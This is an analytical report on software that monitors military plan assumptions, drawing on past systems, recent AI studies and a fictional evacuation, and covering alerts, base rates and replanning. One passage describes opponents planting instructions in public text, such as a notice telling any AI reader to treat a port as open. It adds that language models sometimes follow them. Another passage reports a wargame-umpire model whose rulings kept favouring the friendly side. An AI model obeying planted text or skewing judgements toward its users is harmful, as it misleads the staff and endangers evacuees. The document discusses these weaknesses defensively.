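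SRI's plans contained several thousand elements in as many as 25 levels, far more than a staff could search by hand. Because people would carry out the missions, the software relied on reports for the results, and these might come late or never. It therefore recorded each outcome as successful, failed or unknown.

The wider air-planning programme ended in December 1998, about twenty months into a three-year project. SRI had built a basic simulator but never ran its planned experiments with it. Myers reports that two other DARPA programmes, one on managing surveillance and one on small units, were taking up parts of the framework. The programme's shared plan format was also a problem. It stored actions and conditions as plain text, so other software could display SRI's plans but could not interpret them well enough to check them.

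*Adaptive Plan Monitoring Systems for Military Decision Support*, by Allen and McCormick, describes two monitors that Lockheed Martin developed in the early 2000s. In Vigilant Advisor, built for Army manoeuvre and logistics, officers specified what to watch and could change it at any time. Small programs moved across the network to the data sources, switched to alternatives when a source was unavailable and stored information while the connection was down. The Air Campaign Monitor instead used a model of air operations to determine what to watch. If the plan contained an unfamiliar type of activity, the system applied the warnings it already held for the more general type. It also estimated severity, so an aircraft a few metres outside its corridor did not count as a serious threat to the plan.

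Lockheed demonstrated Vigilant Advisor in two Army technology programmes and was still working on the air monitor when Allen and McCormick wrote. Neither system seems to appear in later public records.

The US Army's Automated Planning Framework took officers through the steps of the military decision-making process on screen. Bailey (2017), in *Commanders plan; autonomy facilitates*, reports that it could sound an alert when a condition set in advance was met, such as confirmation of enemy tanks in a certain place. The Army planned to move part of the framework into its new command-post software before a test in September 2018. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), written largely by Army researchers, says that the framework's plan monitor compares planned with actual progress. The paper calls the automation "foundational"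 and does not say whether the framework was fielded. Comparing progress is useful, but a force can be on schedule even when an assumption behind its plan, such as the host government's consent, is about to fail.

The French project ANTICIPE came closest to this subject. *AI in support of complex decision-making*, a set of slides by Desclaux, a retired French air force general, lists "Are my Assumptions still valid?" among the questions the project was meant to answer. ANTICIPE linked each critical information requirement to triggers (events that might reveal the critical information) and each trigger to cues (weak signals that mean little by themselves).

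In the slides' fictional scenario, the commander needs to know whether a hostile country or its proxies are preparing an offensive. One trigger is the behaviour of a local militia, and one cue is that the militia has shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. When a radio warning to a pilot mentions such missiles, the system matches it to the cue and links it through the trigger to the commander's question, and the staff restricts helicopter flights. People curate the cues and check the matches. Desclaux presents a design and a worked scenario but no results, and no later account of the project is easy to find.

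None of these descriptions includes a trial in which staffs with a monitor caught failures that other staffs missed. Most of the systems disappeared early, but that is weak evidence against the idea, since programmes end for many reasons. All the systems needed somebody to encode the subject beforehand, though this did not always take long. When SRI moved its framework to a new fictional theatre, rewriting the data took four or five working days and the planning strategies needed no changes. That is a short time for an air campaign, but it is about half the length of a ten-day evacuation.

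### Language models as monitors

A language model removes much of that delay. It needs no prior coding to connect "the north quay is out of action until the crane is cleared" with a timetable that calls the same place Berth 2.

Experiments so far have used this ability mainly to prepare plans. In one published in Small Wars Journal, AI agents on a Palantir platform turned orders into lists of facts, assumptions, constraints, shortfalls and risks. A monitor could start from such a list, but the agents produced it for mission analysis and did not track whether the assumptions still held.

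The most serious risk is that the model misses a link. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell that something in their memory was no longer true. It used 400 scenarios on everyday topics, with three questions for each, and the best model got 55.2% right. Models often found the new evidence but failed to act on it. They had trouble recognising that one change should also cast doubt on related information, and they often accepted an outdated premise in a question. An officer who asks which families should get tomorrow's 600 places may therefore get a plausible answer that ignores the closed berth, even though the model has already read about it. The test was not military, and it dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better, but it measures the skill a monitor needs.

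In a military example from the mission-analysis benchmark MA-Bench, set in a fictional crisis over Cuba, a good brief had to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the government's hold. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the government's vulnerabilities in one section and called for publishing evidence of killings in another, but did not connect the two. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of five models from low to high, scores changed by at most 0.08 and sometimes fell.

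A model can also invent a link, for instance by applying a closure notice to the wrong port. Nobody has measured how often this happens in plan monitoring, but MA-Bench suggests that omissions and errors are separate weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the benchmark's listed mistakes, about three per brief, but ranked fifth on coverage. A headquarters choosing a model should therefore test for both omissions and errors.

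Finally, the same model may interpret the same report differently on another day. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in repeated conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot, that it was sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The exercise was informal, but inconsistency is a particular problem in a monitor because the staff cannot tell whether the port has changed or only the model's interpretation of it.

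A sensible design limits the language model to reading each report and filling in a short record with the berth, its status, the time of observation and the sentence that gives the status. Ordinary software then compares the record with the threshold, in the same way every time. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI agents in general. The language model identifies where the values for an action come from, but never writes them itself. After the action, fixed checks run first, and then a model judges whether the result is supported, contradicted or unknown, citing its evidence.

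The staff can check that evidence if it appears beside the warning. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded a trial of a tool that showed evidence in this way for a different planning task, predicting how governments and other groups would react to events. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues had two former planners use it on the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. The planners could read the source text behind the model's description of each group. An answer took ten to fifteen minutes, on a model that was modest even in January 2024. The planners also belonged to the research team, so the trial is better evidence about the tool's design than about its value.

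No public trial or experiment from 2025 or 2026 shows a system monitoring the assumptions of a military plan. The nearest claims come from a vendor, Cougaar Software. Its *Military Adaptive Planning* describes a "Living Plan" that links the plan's content to the mission's assumptions and monitors execution. Its *Marine Corps Adaptive Planning (MCAP)* adds alerts about changes in critical battlefield conditions. If both work as described, the company has most of the necessary parts, but no independent test seems to be public. The US Army's new Joint Planning Services addresses a more basic problem. According to AFCEA, planners lose track of versions when they work across several applications. This has to be fixed before software can monitor assumptions reliably, because otherwise it could check reports against an outdated plan.

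### Missing and outdated reports

Suppose the noon count from the pier does not arrive. The radio may have failed, the embarkation officer may be busy, or the pier may be under fire. A monitor that warns only when it receives a bad number will give no warning in any of these cases.

A monitor needs at least three states, because a lack of new readings doesn't confirm that an assumption still holds. An indicator is holding if its latest reading is recent enough and within its threshold. It is failing if a recent reading is past the threshold. It is unknown in every other case, including when two sources disagree. The assumption is failing if any essential indicator is failing, and it is holding only if all the essential indicators are holding.

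On the morning of Day 4, for example, 1,800 people have left on schedule and the pier count looks perfect, but the harbour survey due at the end of Day 3 has not come in. The monitor should show the port's status as unknown and remind the logistics section to get the survey. Myers planned something similar for SRI's framework, with time limits so that the planner would not wait forever for missing information.

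Units should also report what they observed and when. "No mines reported" may mean that nobody looked, so the escort ships should report that they searched the channel at 0600 and found none.

The timestamp on a reading should record when somebody observed the fact, not when the message arrived. A report that waited six hours for a network connection is already six hours old when it arrives, and an old sighting can look new when three headquarters repeat it. How long a reading stays reliable depends on the subject. A depth survey might last several days in calm weather, while the results of a mine search might be of little use by nightfall.

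In *Ego2World* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated kitchens, if an agent has gone a set number of steps without seeing an object it needs, it looks again before continuing. This simple rule would transfer well to a headquarters, where an outdated indicator should prompt a request for a new observation, sent to somebody who can make it.

Some assumptions have no good indicator. The staff cannot observe whether the host government intends to renew its consent after Day 7, or whether a faction's leaders have privately decided to end the ceasefire. It can watch for partial signs, such as a minister's statements, and the political adviser can ask the ministry. If neither works, the display should show "not monitored" and a date for a person to review the assumption. The staff should also put more effort into hedging, since it may get no warning.

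### An opponent who knows what the staff watches

Every indicator in the port table measures something an opponent might influence. A faction that wants to surprise the force can hide its guns until the last night. One that wants to stop the evacuation without fighting can send a forged closure notice. A faction could also cause harmless alarms every few hours until the watch officers stop responding, and then attack.

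AI's success at chess and Go gives little reassurance here. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* points out that the programs had full knowledge of the board, whereas military information is often incomplete and sometimes deceptive. The Copilot study similarly warns that language models have little protection against untrue information. Unlike the game-playing programs, language models are also vulnerable to instructions that an opponent plants in text, such as a line in a public notice telling any AI reader to treat the port as open, and models sometimes follow such instructions.

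One of the sample inputs in ANTICIPE's slides is a news item from the hostile country, announcing that it will deploy long-range air defence missiles. The announcement may be true, but the hostile government can choose what its media say and when. If software treats such items as cues, that government can set off the monitor's alarms.

The best protection is to prefer indicators that are hard to fake. For example, the force's own embarkation officer counts people onto ships, and an opponent would struggle to falsify that count without being on the pier. A closure notice is very easy to forge, so the software should require a second, independent source before the staff turns ships away. Two news sites quoting the same ministry are not independent. The staff should also guard the list of indicators and thresholds as closely as the plan, because anyone who has it knows how far they can go without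 triggering a warning.

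## Deciding when a warning should reach the commander

If a berth closes for repairs on Day 2 of the evacuation, software can detect the change by comparing the harbour master's notice with the plan. Deciding whether to tell the commander is much harder. That depends on which ships need the berth, whether the logistics section has already retimed them, how long the repairs will take and what else the commander is doing, and the notice contains little of this information.

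Sending the commander every warning is not a safe default. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there. HSE wants every alarm to be relevant to the person who receives it, to have a defined response and to leave enough time to carry it out.

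### The value of an alert

SRI International, which had built the air-campaign framework with its assumption monitors, later studied this problem for small Army units and teams of robots. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes the Execution Assistant, software that compared incoming reports with a plan and alerted the person in charge. The system is old, but its designers explained in unusual detail how it selected which alerts to send.

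They sorted alerts into eight types, which generally need different monitoring techniques. In the evacuation, the types might look like this:

- **Plan constraint violated:** a convoy is late for its ship.
- **Policy constraint violated:** an escort ship's fuel falls below the safe minimum.
- **New opportunity:** a survey shows that the second port can take large ships.
- **Adversarial activity:** armed men appear beside the road.
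- **Projected problem, opportunity or enemy action:** at the present rate, people will still be waiting after Day 10.
- **Contingency plan suggested:** the conditions for a branch plan are met.
- **System problem:** reports from the pier have stopped.
- **Reporting requirement:** something has happened that the commander asked to hear about, even though no step in the plan depends on it.

Wilkins and colleagues thought the important quantities could not be measured precisely enough for a formula to decide when a warning should reach the commander.

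A staff can distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. The value of information is how much it would help the recipient make a decision, and it is zero if the recipient already knows it. The value of an alert also depends on how disruptive the interruption would be. News that a berth has reopened may be useful, but it can wait while the commander is dealing with casualties. A reminder that the host government's letter lapses tonight contains nothing new, but it justifies an interruption if the commander seems to have forgotten.

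The assistant estimated these values with rules drawn from military experts and gave each alert one of four priorities. Wilkins and colleagues preferred priority levels to exact scores because a precise number from a poor model creates false confidence. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises earlier research on timing, in which holding notices until a natural break in someone's work reduced frustration and improved reaction times.

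To avoid repeating itself, the assistant kept a history of its alerts about each unit and place. It held back similar alerts for 90 seconds if they concerned hostile forces and 120 seconds if they concerned friendly ones. It also checked whether a threat had become significantly stronger or closer, and merged related alerts about subordinate units into one about their parent unit. Alerts expired after 12 minutes and were no longer a reason to hold back new ones, since the user might have forgotten them.

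Those times suit a firefight. For the evacuation, an alert could sensibly expire at the change of watch, when an officer who hasn't seen it takes over.

### What the evaluations found

SRI tested the Army version on a simulated battalion operation lasting 13.5 hours. The last 90 minutes, simulated in full detail, produced more than 45,000 events. Over the whole operation, the battalion's assistant issued 78 alerts, 26 of them at the highest priority. A company's assistant issued 36 and a platoon's issued seven, because each assistant monitored its own unit's plan.

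SRI and its military experts concluded that the software had caught every important situation. They judged fewer than 10% of the alerts not worth sending, and none of those had the highest priority. This is a good result for the filtering, but the main outside evaluators were also collaborators on the project. They judged a list of alerts, and nobody measured whether a battalion commander could use them. All but five of the 78 alerts came in the last 90 minutes, roughly one every 75 seconds, and Wilkins and colleagues had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm performance.

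The robot version took about one person-week to adapt. SRI ran it with two robots pursuing two others and again reported that it caught every important situation, but SRI did not count unwanted alerts. The way it handled lost targets is worth copying. When a robot lost sight of its target, its control software needed that information at once, but the system alerted the human only if the robot failed to find the target again within a set interval.

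A more recent experiment, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), did measure the effect on people. Twenty participants supervised a real robot exploring an outdoor area while also checking its object labels. One version of the robot asked for help whenever it crossed a fixed threshold, such as barely moving for 12 seconds. Another had learned from past missions when it was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to help.

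The learned version sent an average of 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 for the fixed thresholds. With the learned version, the robot also explored more ground (678 square metres against 596), and participants reported a lower workload. However, most participants were novices, and a stuck robot is a far simpler problem than a ceasefire that may not hold. The learned version also had records of many earlier missions, whereas a headquarters may run only one evacuation of this kind.

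### From a sign to a decision

Suppose the evacuation staff estimates a 5% chance that the port will close within 48 hours. The embarkation officer then reports that the harbour tugs have left. The staff believes the tugs leave before 80% of closures, but also in 10% of 48-hour periods when the port stays open.

In 1,000 such periods, the port would close in 50, and the tugs would leave in 40 of those. It would stay open in 950, and the tugs would leave in 95 of those. The tugs would therefore leave 135 times, and the port would close in 40 of those cases, or about 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer:

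(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.30

An officer who remembers only the 80% will badly overestimate the danger. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this mistake the base-rate trap.

Whether 30% is enough to act on depends on the costs. The staff can measure these in evacuee-days, where one evacuee-day is one person waiting one extra day. Over the next 48 hours, 1,200 people are due to sail. If the staff switches them to the second port now, they will sail half a day late on average, which costs 600 evacuee-days whether or not the first port closes. If it waits and the port closes, they will sail two days late, which costs 2,400. With *p* as the chance of closure, switching pays when:

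*p* × 2,400 > 600, or *p* > 25%

At 30%, waiting loses about 710 evacuee-days on average, so switching is better by a thin margin. If the staff had started from 4% instead of 5%, the updated chance would have been exactly 25%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a port closing to within one percentage point. The calculation also leaves out the dangers of the second port and the end of the ceasefire agreement on Day 10.

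A third option is to check first. The escort ships report on the channel every six hours. Suppose trouble in the channel is as reliable a sign as the missing tugs, and independent of them. A report of trouble would raise the chance of closure to 77%, while a clear channel would lower it to 9%. Waiting for the report and acting on it reduces the average loss from 600 evacuee-days to about 330. The port might close during the wait, which adds about 50 evacuee-days if closure is equally likely at any hour. Checking is still much better than switching at once, even though the chance of closure has already passed 25%.

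Research on AI agents supports judging a warning by the response it leads to. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, built a program that predicted when an agent was about to fail and then interrupted it. The predictor scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the interruptions cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points because they disrupted tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

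By their rule, interrupting helps only if the failure rate exceeds *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*), where *d* is the share of tasks that would otherwise succeed but that interruption ruins, and *r* is the share of tasks that would otherwise fail but that it rescues. The port calculation has the same form. An unnecessary switch loses 600 evacuee-days and a necessary one saves 1,800, so the threshold is 600 ÷ (1,800 + 600), or 25%.

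Robot monitors have the same weakness. In simulated tests reported in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts based on the usual measures of detection and timing. They passed in none of 15 when the researchers asked whether stopping and resetting the robot after an alarm did better than never intervening. Resets carried a heavy penalty and most runs succeeded anyway, so in the main conditions even a monitor that caught every failure could interrupt only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs before it did worse than never intervening. A response with a smaller penalty reduced the losses considerably, but did not make the monitors clearly worthwhile in those conditions. For the port, this is a reason to prepare first responses that cause little disruption, such as asking for another report or holding one convoy for an hour.

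### The load from forty assumptions

A larger operation might have software checking 40 assumptions every hour, or 960 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the staff gets 9.6 false alarms a day. Suppose one assumption really fails every five days and the software catches 90% of failures, sending one alert for each. That gives 0.18 true alerts a day, so the share of alerts that are true is:

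0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 9.6) ≈ 2%

The number of alerts is manageable by itself. An industry guide quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* allows control-room operators an average of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. But about 53 of every 54 alerts are false, so officers will learn to ignore them. Studies of severe weather warnings cited by *AWARE* (2025) link false alarms to weaker protective responses and less trust in later warnings.

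Catching every failure would barely change the 2% chance that a warning is real, because failures are so rare. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that chance to about 16%, while more frequent checks would lower it. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hidden road hazards. A 1% setting produced 58 false alarms an hour, but the researchers measured this on only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

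The table compares three ways of filtering the alerts. We assume that a second source is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. We also assume that an officer doing triage spends 15 minutes on each alert and dismisses 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones.

| Arrangement | False alarms reaching the commander each day | Share of alerts that are true | Failures the commander hears about | Added delay |
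|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9.6 | 2% | 90% | None |
| Grouped into a report every six hours | 9.6, in four reports | 2% | 90% | Three hours on average, six at most |
| Confirmed by a second source | 0.1 | 63% | 81% | Up to six hours if the source reports that often |
| Staff triage | 1.0 | 15% | 86% | 15 minutes, or longer if nobody is free |

Grouping alerts reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate. Requiring a second source has the largest effect, but the commander hears about fewer real failures. Triage is quick, though it takes an officer about two and a half hours each day.

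Waiting to see whether a reading persists can also help. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that a ten-second delay might cut alarms for low oxygen by 42%, low blood pressure by 11% and slow heartbeat by 55%. These are upper limits, because the data could not show which patients would have got worse. Ten seconds is a short delay on a ward, but counts from the pier arrive only twice a day, so waiting for the next one would delay a warning by about half a day.

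All these figures depend on checks failing independently, and often they don't. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that misleads both sources, such as a forged notice that each of them repeats, about one false alarm a day gets past the second source, and the share of alerts that are true falls from 63% to 13%. A broken sensor can also raise the same false alarm every hour, and a storm can close the port, block the road and cut the radio link at the same time. The chemical engineers' institution IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate beyond what an operator can manage. A monitor that averages ten alerts a day could still produce a flood on the worst day, so it should group alerts that share a likely cause and send the first one immediately.

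Staffs may be tempted to silence a noisy check altogether. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting computer intrusions. Maintainers added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them, and an estimated 86.7% of the exceptions were still in force three years later. Maintainers are under real pressure to add them, as one security centre cited in the paper received at least 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. The obvious precaution for a plan monitor is to give every silenced alert an owner and an expiry date, as with assumptions.

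### Choosing who hears first

A headquarters has to decide in advance who receives each kind of warning. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper on good practice from the Pentagon's joint training staff, advises it to specify who must be told, how soon, and whether an email is enough or a phone call is required. Many headquarters put this in a matrix. The paper also separates critical information requirements from "wake-up criteria", which are events the commander wants to hear about at once but may not need to make a decision on. Confusing the two can draw a senior commander into problems that subordinates should handle.

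Sending a warning straight to the commander is fastest, and it makes sense when the decision belongs to the commander and checking the warning would use up the time left to decide. If an escort ship sights a mine an hour before a loaded ship is due to sail, nobody should wait for the six-hourly report. But the commander then gets unassessed information, and would soon stop reading the alerts if only 2% of them were true.

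A warning should usually go to the assumption's owner before the commander, because the owner can judge the evidence and may be able to solve the problem. The logistics section, for example, can retime ships around a closed berth without involving anyone senior. But an owner may not realise that the closure also affects convoys run by another section, or may be asleep. If the owner has not acknowledged the warning within a set time, the software should pass it to the watch officer.

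**Waiting for the next scheduled review** interrupts nobody and lets the staff consider several weak signs together. With a daily meeting, a warning waits 12 hours on average and up to 24. That delay is acceptable for a slow change, such as more civilians than expected registering over several days.

A review must also cover the plan's assumptions. Salerno (2025), in *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making*, describes an exercise in which the US 1st Armored Division planned to win by moving fast. A difficult river crossing slowed it, and the enemy established a defence. The division assessed the operation every day but did not deliberately re-examine the assumptions behind its plan. Salerno, an officer in the division, recommends that its assessment working group check them routinely.

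For the missing tugs, a combination of routes works best. The logistics section gets the warning at once and asks for the escort ships' report. The commander hears within six hours if that report shows trouble or fails to arrive. No public experiment seems to have compared these routes in a working headquarters, so a staff would have to test them in its own exercises.

### What the warning should contain

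A useful warning states the assumption, the evidence, the confidence, the affected actions and the time left to decide. If the tugs leave at noon, it might read:

> **Assumption in doubt:** the port stays usable and loads 600 people a day.
> **Evidence:** the embarkation officer saw the harbour tugs leave at 1200. No second source has confirmed this yet. Escort ships will report on the channel at 1800.
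> **Confidence:** about a 30% chance that the port closes within 48 hours, up from 5%. Both figures are based on staff estimates.
> **Affected actions:** sailings for 1,200 people and the convoys that bring them to the port.
> **Decide by:** 1900, the latest that tomorrow's ships can change course.

The confidence line should give the source of the number so that the reader has a reason to question it before accepting it. A figure of 30% looks equally reliable whether it comes from records from fifty ports or from one officer's guess. The deadline comes from the plan and shows whether there is time to wait for the 1800 report.

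A shorter message may work better for someone who already knows the situation. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch four simulated drones for problems, with help from a voice assistant. One version of the assistant reported every problem in full, in the order they arose. The other left out details the listener could fill in from an earlier briefing and used the time saved to mention something else. People who heard the shorter alerts caught more problems and did so sooner.

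That assistant also selected which problems to mention, so brevity may not explain the whole improvement. It had a full record of what each participant had been told, which no headquarters software can have for a commander. It is safer to give the commander the decision and the deadline first and keep the full warning one step away, because the officer who takes over the watch at midnight will need all five lines.

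## Re-evaluating the plan when an assumption fails

At the end of Day 3 of the evacuation, a freighter sinks in the channel leading to the port. The second port, the alternative the staff had been considering, uses the same channel. The force has moved 1,800 people, 4,200 are still waiting, and seven days remain before the ceasefire agreement expires. Nobody knows how long a salvage crew will need to clear the wreck.

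Two other exits are available. Aircraft could take 400 people a day from an airfield, and small craft could take 200 a day from a small harbour further along the coast. The commander has to decide how much of the plan to change.

### Five possible responses

| Response | What favours it | Example from the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The failure affects no remaining task, or will pass before it does | The wreck blocks a berth that no ship needs |
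| Adjust | The same tasks still work with different times or quantities | Ships can pass the wreck only at high tide, so convoys leave later |
| Use a branch plan | The staff prepared for this failure, and the branch's own assumptions still hold | The second port has a separate channel and can open |
| Repair part of the plan | One part has failed and the rest is sound | The force keeps the assembly area but replaces everything after it |
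| Plan afresh | The force can no longer achieve the purpose this way, or most parts have failed | Fighting resumes around the assembly area |

It makes sense to consider these in sequence, because each usually changes more orders than the one before. A branch plan is often the quickest large change, but it has its own assumptions. The branch for this evacuation assumed that the second port would stay open if the first closed, but a single wreck has closed both.

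The choice between repairing a plan and starting again is harder. A repair is faster and leaves most subordinates doing what they already understand, but it keeps features that suited the old situation. The evacuation has one assembly area because it had one port. With an airfield inland and a harbour down the coast, two assembly areas might work better, but a staff that only replaces the port is unlikely to consider them. As a rough test, the staff can count the orders that a repair would change. If it would change most of them, the staff is already writing a new plan and should do so deliberately.

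Commanders who replan rarely start from nothing. The U.S. Army's *ALL ACCORDING TO PLAN* describes crisis planning as a quick, less structured process in which the commander chooses a course of action based on current information and the objectives of an earlier contingency plan.

Changing orders disrupts the work of the convoy commanders, ships' captains, guards and aircrews who are carrying out the old plan, even when the new one is better. Each has to receive the change, understand it and rework their own part. A convoy that is out of radio contact will deliver 300 people to a port with no ships. Subordinates also lose some of what they learned while preparing, and they have not learned the new plan in the same way. Smith, Sprinkle and colleagues (2015) point out in *“Fixing” the Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* that planning is partly a way of fixing the mission and its possible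 variations in people's minds, so that they can adapt quickly later.

Replanning also takes time, and if the force stood still for a day while the staff wrote a new plan, it would lose up to 600 places. But every workable plan uses the airfield, so the commander can start flights on Day 4 while the staff works on the rest of the plan.

### Moving the remaining 4,200 people

The airfield alone is too slow:

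4,200 ÷ 400 = 10.5 days

The last flight would leave halfway through Day 14. By the end of Day 10, 2,800 more people would be out and 1,400 would still be in the country without the protection of the ceasefire agreement. Adding the small harbour brings the total back to the original rate:

4,200 ÷ (400 + 200) = 7 days

This finishes at the end of Day 10, with no time to spare.

The staff could also hold the convoys and wait for the port. Each day of waiting loses 600 places, so waiting is better than using the airfield alone only if the port reopens within two and a third days. Flying people out in the meantime is much better, because the port would then have to load only the 1,400 people the aircraft cannot take. The force could still finish on time if the port reopened two-thirds of the way through Day 8.

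Each option replaces the failed assumption with new ones.

| Option | New assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The host government lets military aircraft land, although its letter covers only ships and troops | There are no flights, and the harbour alone would need 21 days |
| Both | Enough aircraft, crews and fuel arrive every day | Each lost day leaves 400 people waiting |
| Both | The road from the assembly area to the airfield stays open | Aircraft leave empty |
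| Both | An airport abroad accepts 400 arrivals a day | Flights stop |
| Airfield alone | The ceasefire parties and the host government extend their agreements to Day 14 | 1,400 people are stranded after Day 10 |
| Airfield and harbour | The sea stays calm enough for small craft | Each lost day leaves 200 people waiting |
| Airfield and harbour | Guards meant for one port can protect two sites | One site has to close |
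| Airfield and harbour | Both sites start on Day 4 and never fall behind | A day lost at both leaves 600 people waiting |

Using the airfield alone depends heavily on two political extensions. With the harbour added, the force needs the host government's consent only until Day 10, as before, but everything has to work every day. Comparing 10.5 days with seven doesn't show this difference. Each new row also needs an owner and an expiry date, as in the original plan.

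### Checking the new plan

Planning software can produce a detailed plan that experienced officers reject at once. To find out why, researchers at Klein Associates, an American firm that studied expert decision-making, watched joint exercises, interviewed air campaign planners and observed Pentagon planning staff in a simulation. They found that planners judged qualities such as robustness by operational standards, while the software used computational ones. The firm then built the Bed-Down Critic, named after the military term for assigning aircraft to bases. It highlighted likely problems and vulnerable assumptions while officers were still working on a plan, and summarised the plan's quality, but did not write plans itself.

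The research describes what experts look for, but it does not show that the plans they prefer turn out better. Still, a planner with those concerns would quickly object to the combined option because it has no slack and spreads the guards thinly.

**Checking dependencies** means tracing every part of the plan that relied on the failed assumption. The port closure affects the convoy timetable, the ships and the port guards, but also the medical post on the pier and the fuel stored beside it. When these links are stored as data, editing the plan can introduce new errors. Arcila and Reece (2010), in *Encoding Plans Using the Military Scenario Definition Language (MSDL)*, found that deleting an objective from a plan did not delete the tasks' references to it, which left the planning system in an endless loop looking for the missing objective. A file could contain thousands of such references,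 so the team wrote scripts to find the broken ones. A written order has the same problem if its medical annex still sends ambulances to the closed pier.

**Checking time and resources** is mostly arithmetic, and a staff can repeat it throughout the operation. Smith and colleagues built a prototype that compared the running operation with the plan and showed the result as a single green, amber or red button, based on the measure that was furthest from the plan. It could simulate a 20-minute battalion fight in under two minutes. The developers estimated that a reasonably experienced staff would need about an hour to set up, play and record the same fight by hand, but they had no measurements of staffs working with and without the tool. They chose not to have the tool name a winning course of action because they thought automated decisions discouraged critical thinking.

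**Simulating many futures** shows how fragile a plan is. Suppose bad weather closes the airfield on one day in ten and the small harbour on one day in five, independently of each other. The combined option finishes on time only if neither site loses a day:

(0.9 × 0.8)⁷ ≈ 0.10

The combined plan, which finishes exactly on time on paper, would do so in practice about one time in ten. On average, it would leave 560 people behind after Day 10, compared with 1,680 for the airfield alone. It is still clearly the better option, but the political adviser should ask for a longer ceasefire now. The two sites would move 520 people on an average day, so two extra days would normally be enough.

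The result also depends on whether the closures are linked. If the harbour is always closed when the airfield is, the chance of finishing on time rises to 21%. The average number left behind stays at 560, so more people must be left behind on average when the plan runs late. Simple formulas no longer work when storms last several days and late convoys form queues, so simulation becomes more useful. A program can run the plan thousands of times and count how many people remain after each run.

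**Wargaming** adds an opponent who chooses what to do. Weather closes the small harbour at random, but a hostile faction would close it when that would do the most harm, perhaps after the guards had moved to the airfield. Planners should not substitute a simulation's probabilities for the faction's decision.

### Deep Green and forecasting during an operation

DARPA tried to have software explore possible futures during an operation. Its Deep Green programme, which began in 2008, was meant to spot a plan going wrong and prepare options before the commander needed them, according to USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008).

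The commander would draw a plan on a tablet and explain it aloud, and the software would turn both into structured data. A simulation then ran friendly courses of action against enemy ones and arranged the outcomes in a branching "futures graph". A component called Crystal Ball estimated how likely each future was. During the operation, it would update those estimates from incoming reports, discard futures that had become very unlikely and prompt the commander to prepare options for those becoming more likely.

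*DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, in Defense Industry Daily, quotes DARPA as wanting commanders to create options ahead of events "rather than repairing the plan", so that they would rarely be without a choice. Such a system might have prompted planners on Day 1 of the evacuation to find an alternative to the port, but only if someone had included a blocked channel among the possible events.

DARPA also acknowledged that leaders in the field generally did not want courses of action written by machines. It planned to start with options from people and have software produce variations on them.

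Getting a plan into the system was laborious. Arcila and Reece, members of the programme's test team, report that the existing data language could describe units and terrain but not tasks or their order. Extending it took months. The software had no condition for "seize", so the team defined it as a friendly unit entering the objective while no enemy platoon remained there. Military experts had to leave out parts of their handwritten plans that the computer could not represent.

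DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2012), a budget document, lists Deep Green among the command and control programmes whose completion reduced spending in the 2013 financial year. It does not assess whether the idea worked. The drawing and speech interface was carried forward as Sketch-Thru-Plan, which Army and Marine Corps organisations took up for experiments and exercises. In a 2013 test, twelve experienced soldiers placed units and symbols on a map much faster with it than with the Army's standard software. This is evidence that the interface was useful, but not that Deep Green's forecasts were accurate.

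Language models have since removed some of the encoding work, but they do not solve the harder problem of knowing whether the simulated futures resemble what will actually happen.

### A language model as wargame umpire

Officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College tried using a language model to judge the outcome of each move in a war game. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, a Small Wars Journal article by an instructor and two students, describes the experiment. They gave the model doctrine, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, and told it to act as an impartial umpire. The staff then played two courses of action.

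For the first, the staff described every friendly action in detail. The model's rulings kept favouring the friendly side, and people often had to correct them. For the second, the staff ran two copies of the model in parallel, one with the detailed prompt and one with only the main effort and key tasks. They found the rulings from the shorter prompt far more realistic.

In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model ruled that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. This looked too optimistic to the staff. When they asked for the reasoning, the model pointed to the air support, attack helicopters and artillery available to the battalion. The officers realised they had been assuming, without saying so, that this support would achieve little. They replayed the turn with weaker support:

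| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
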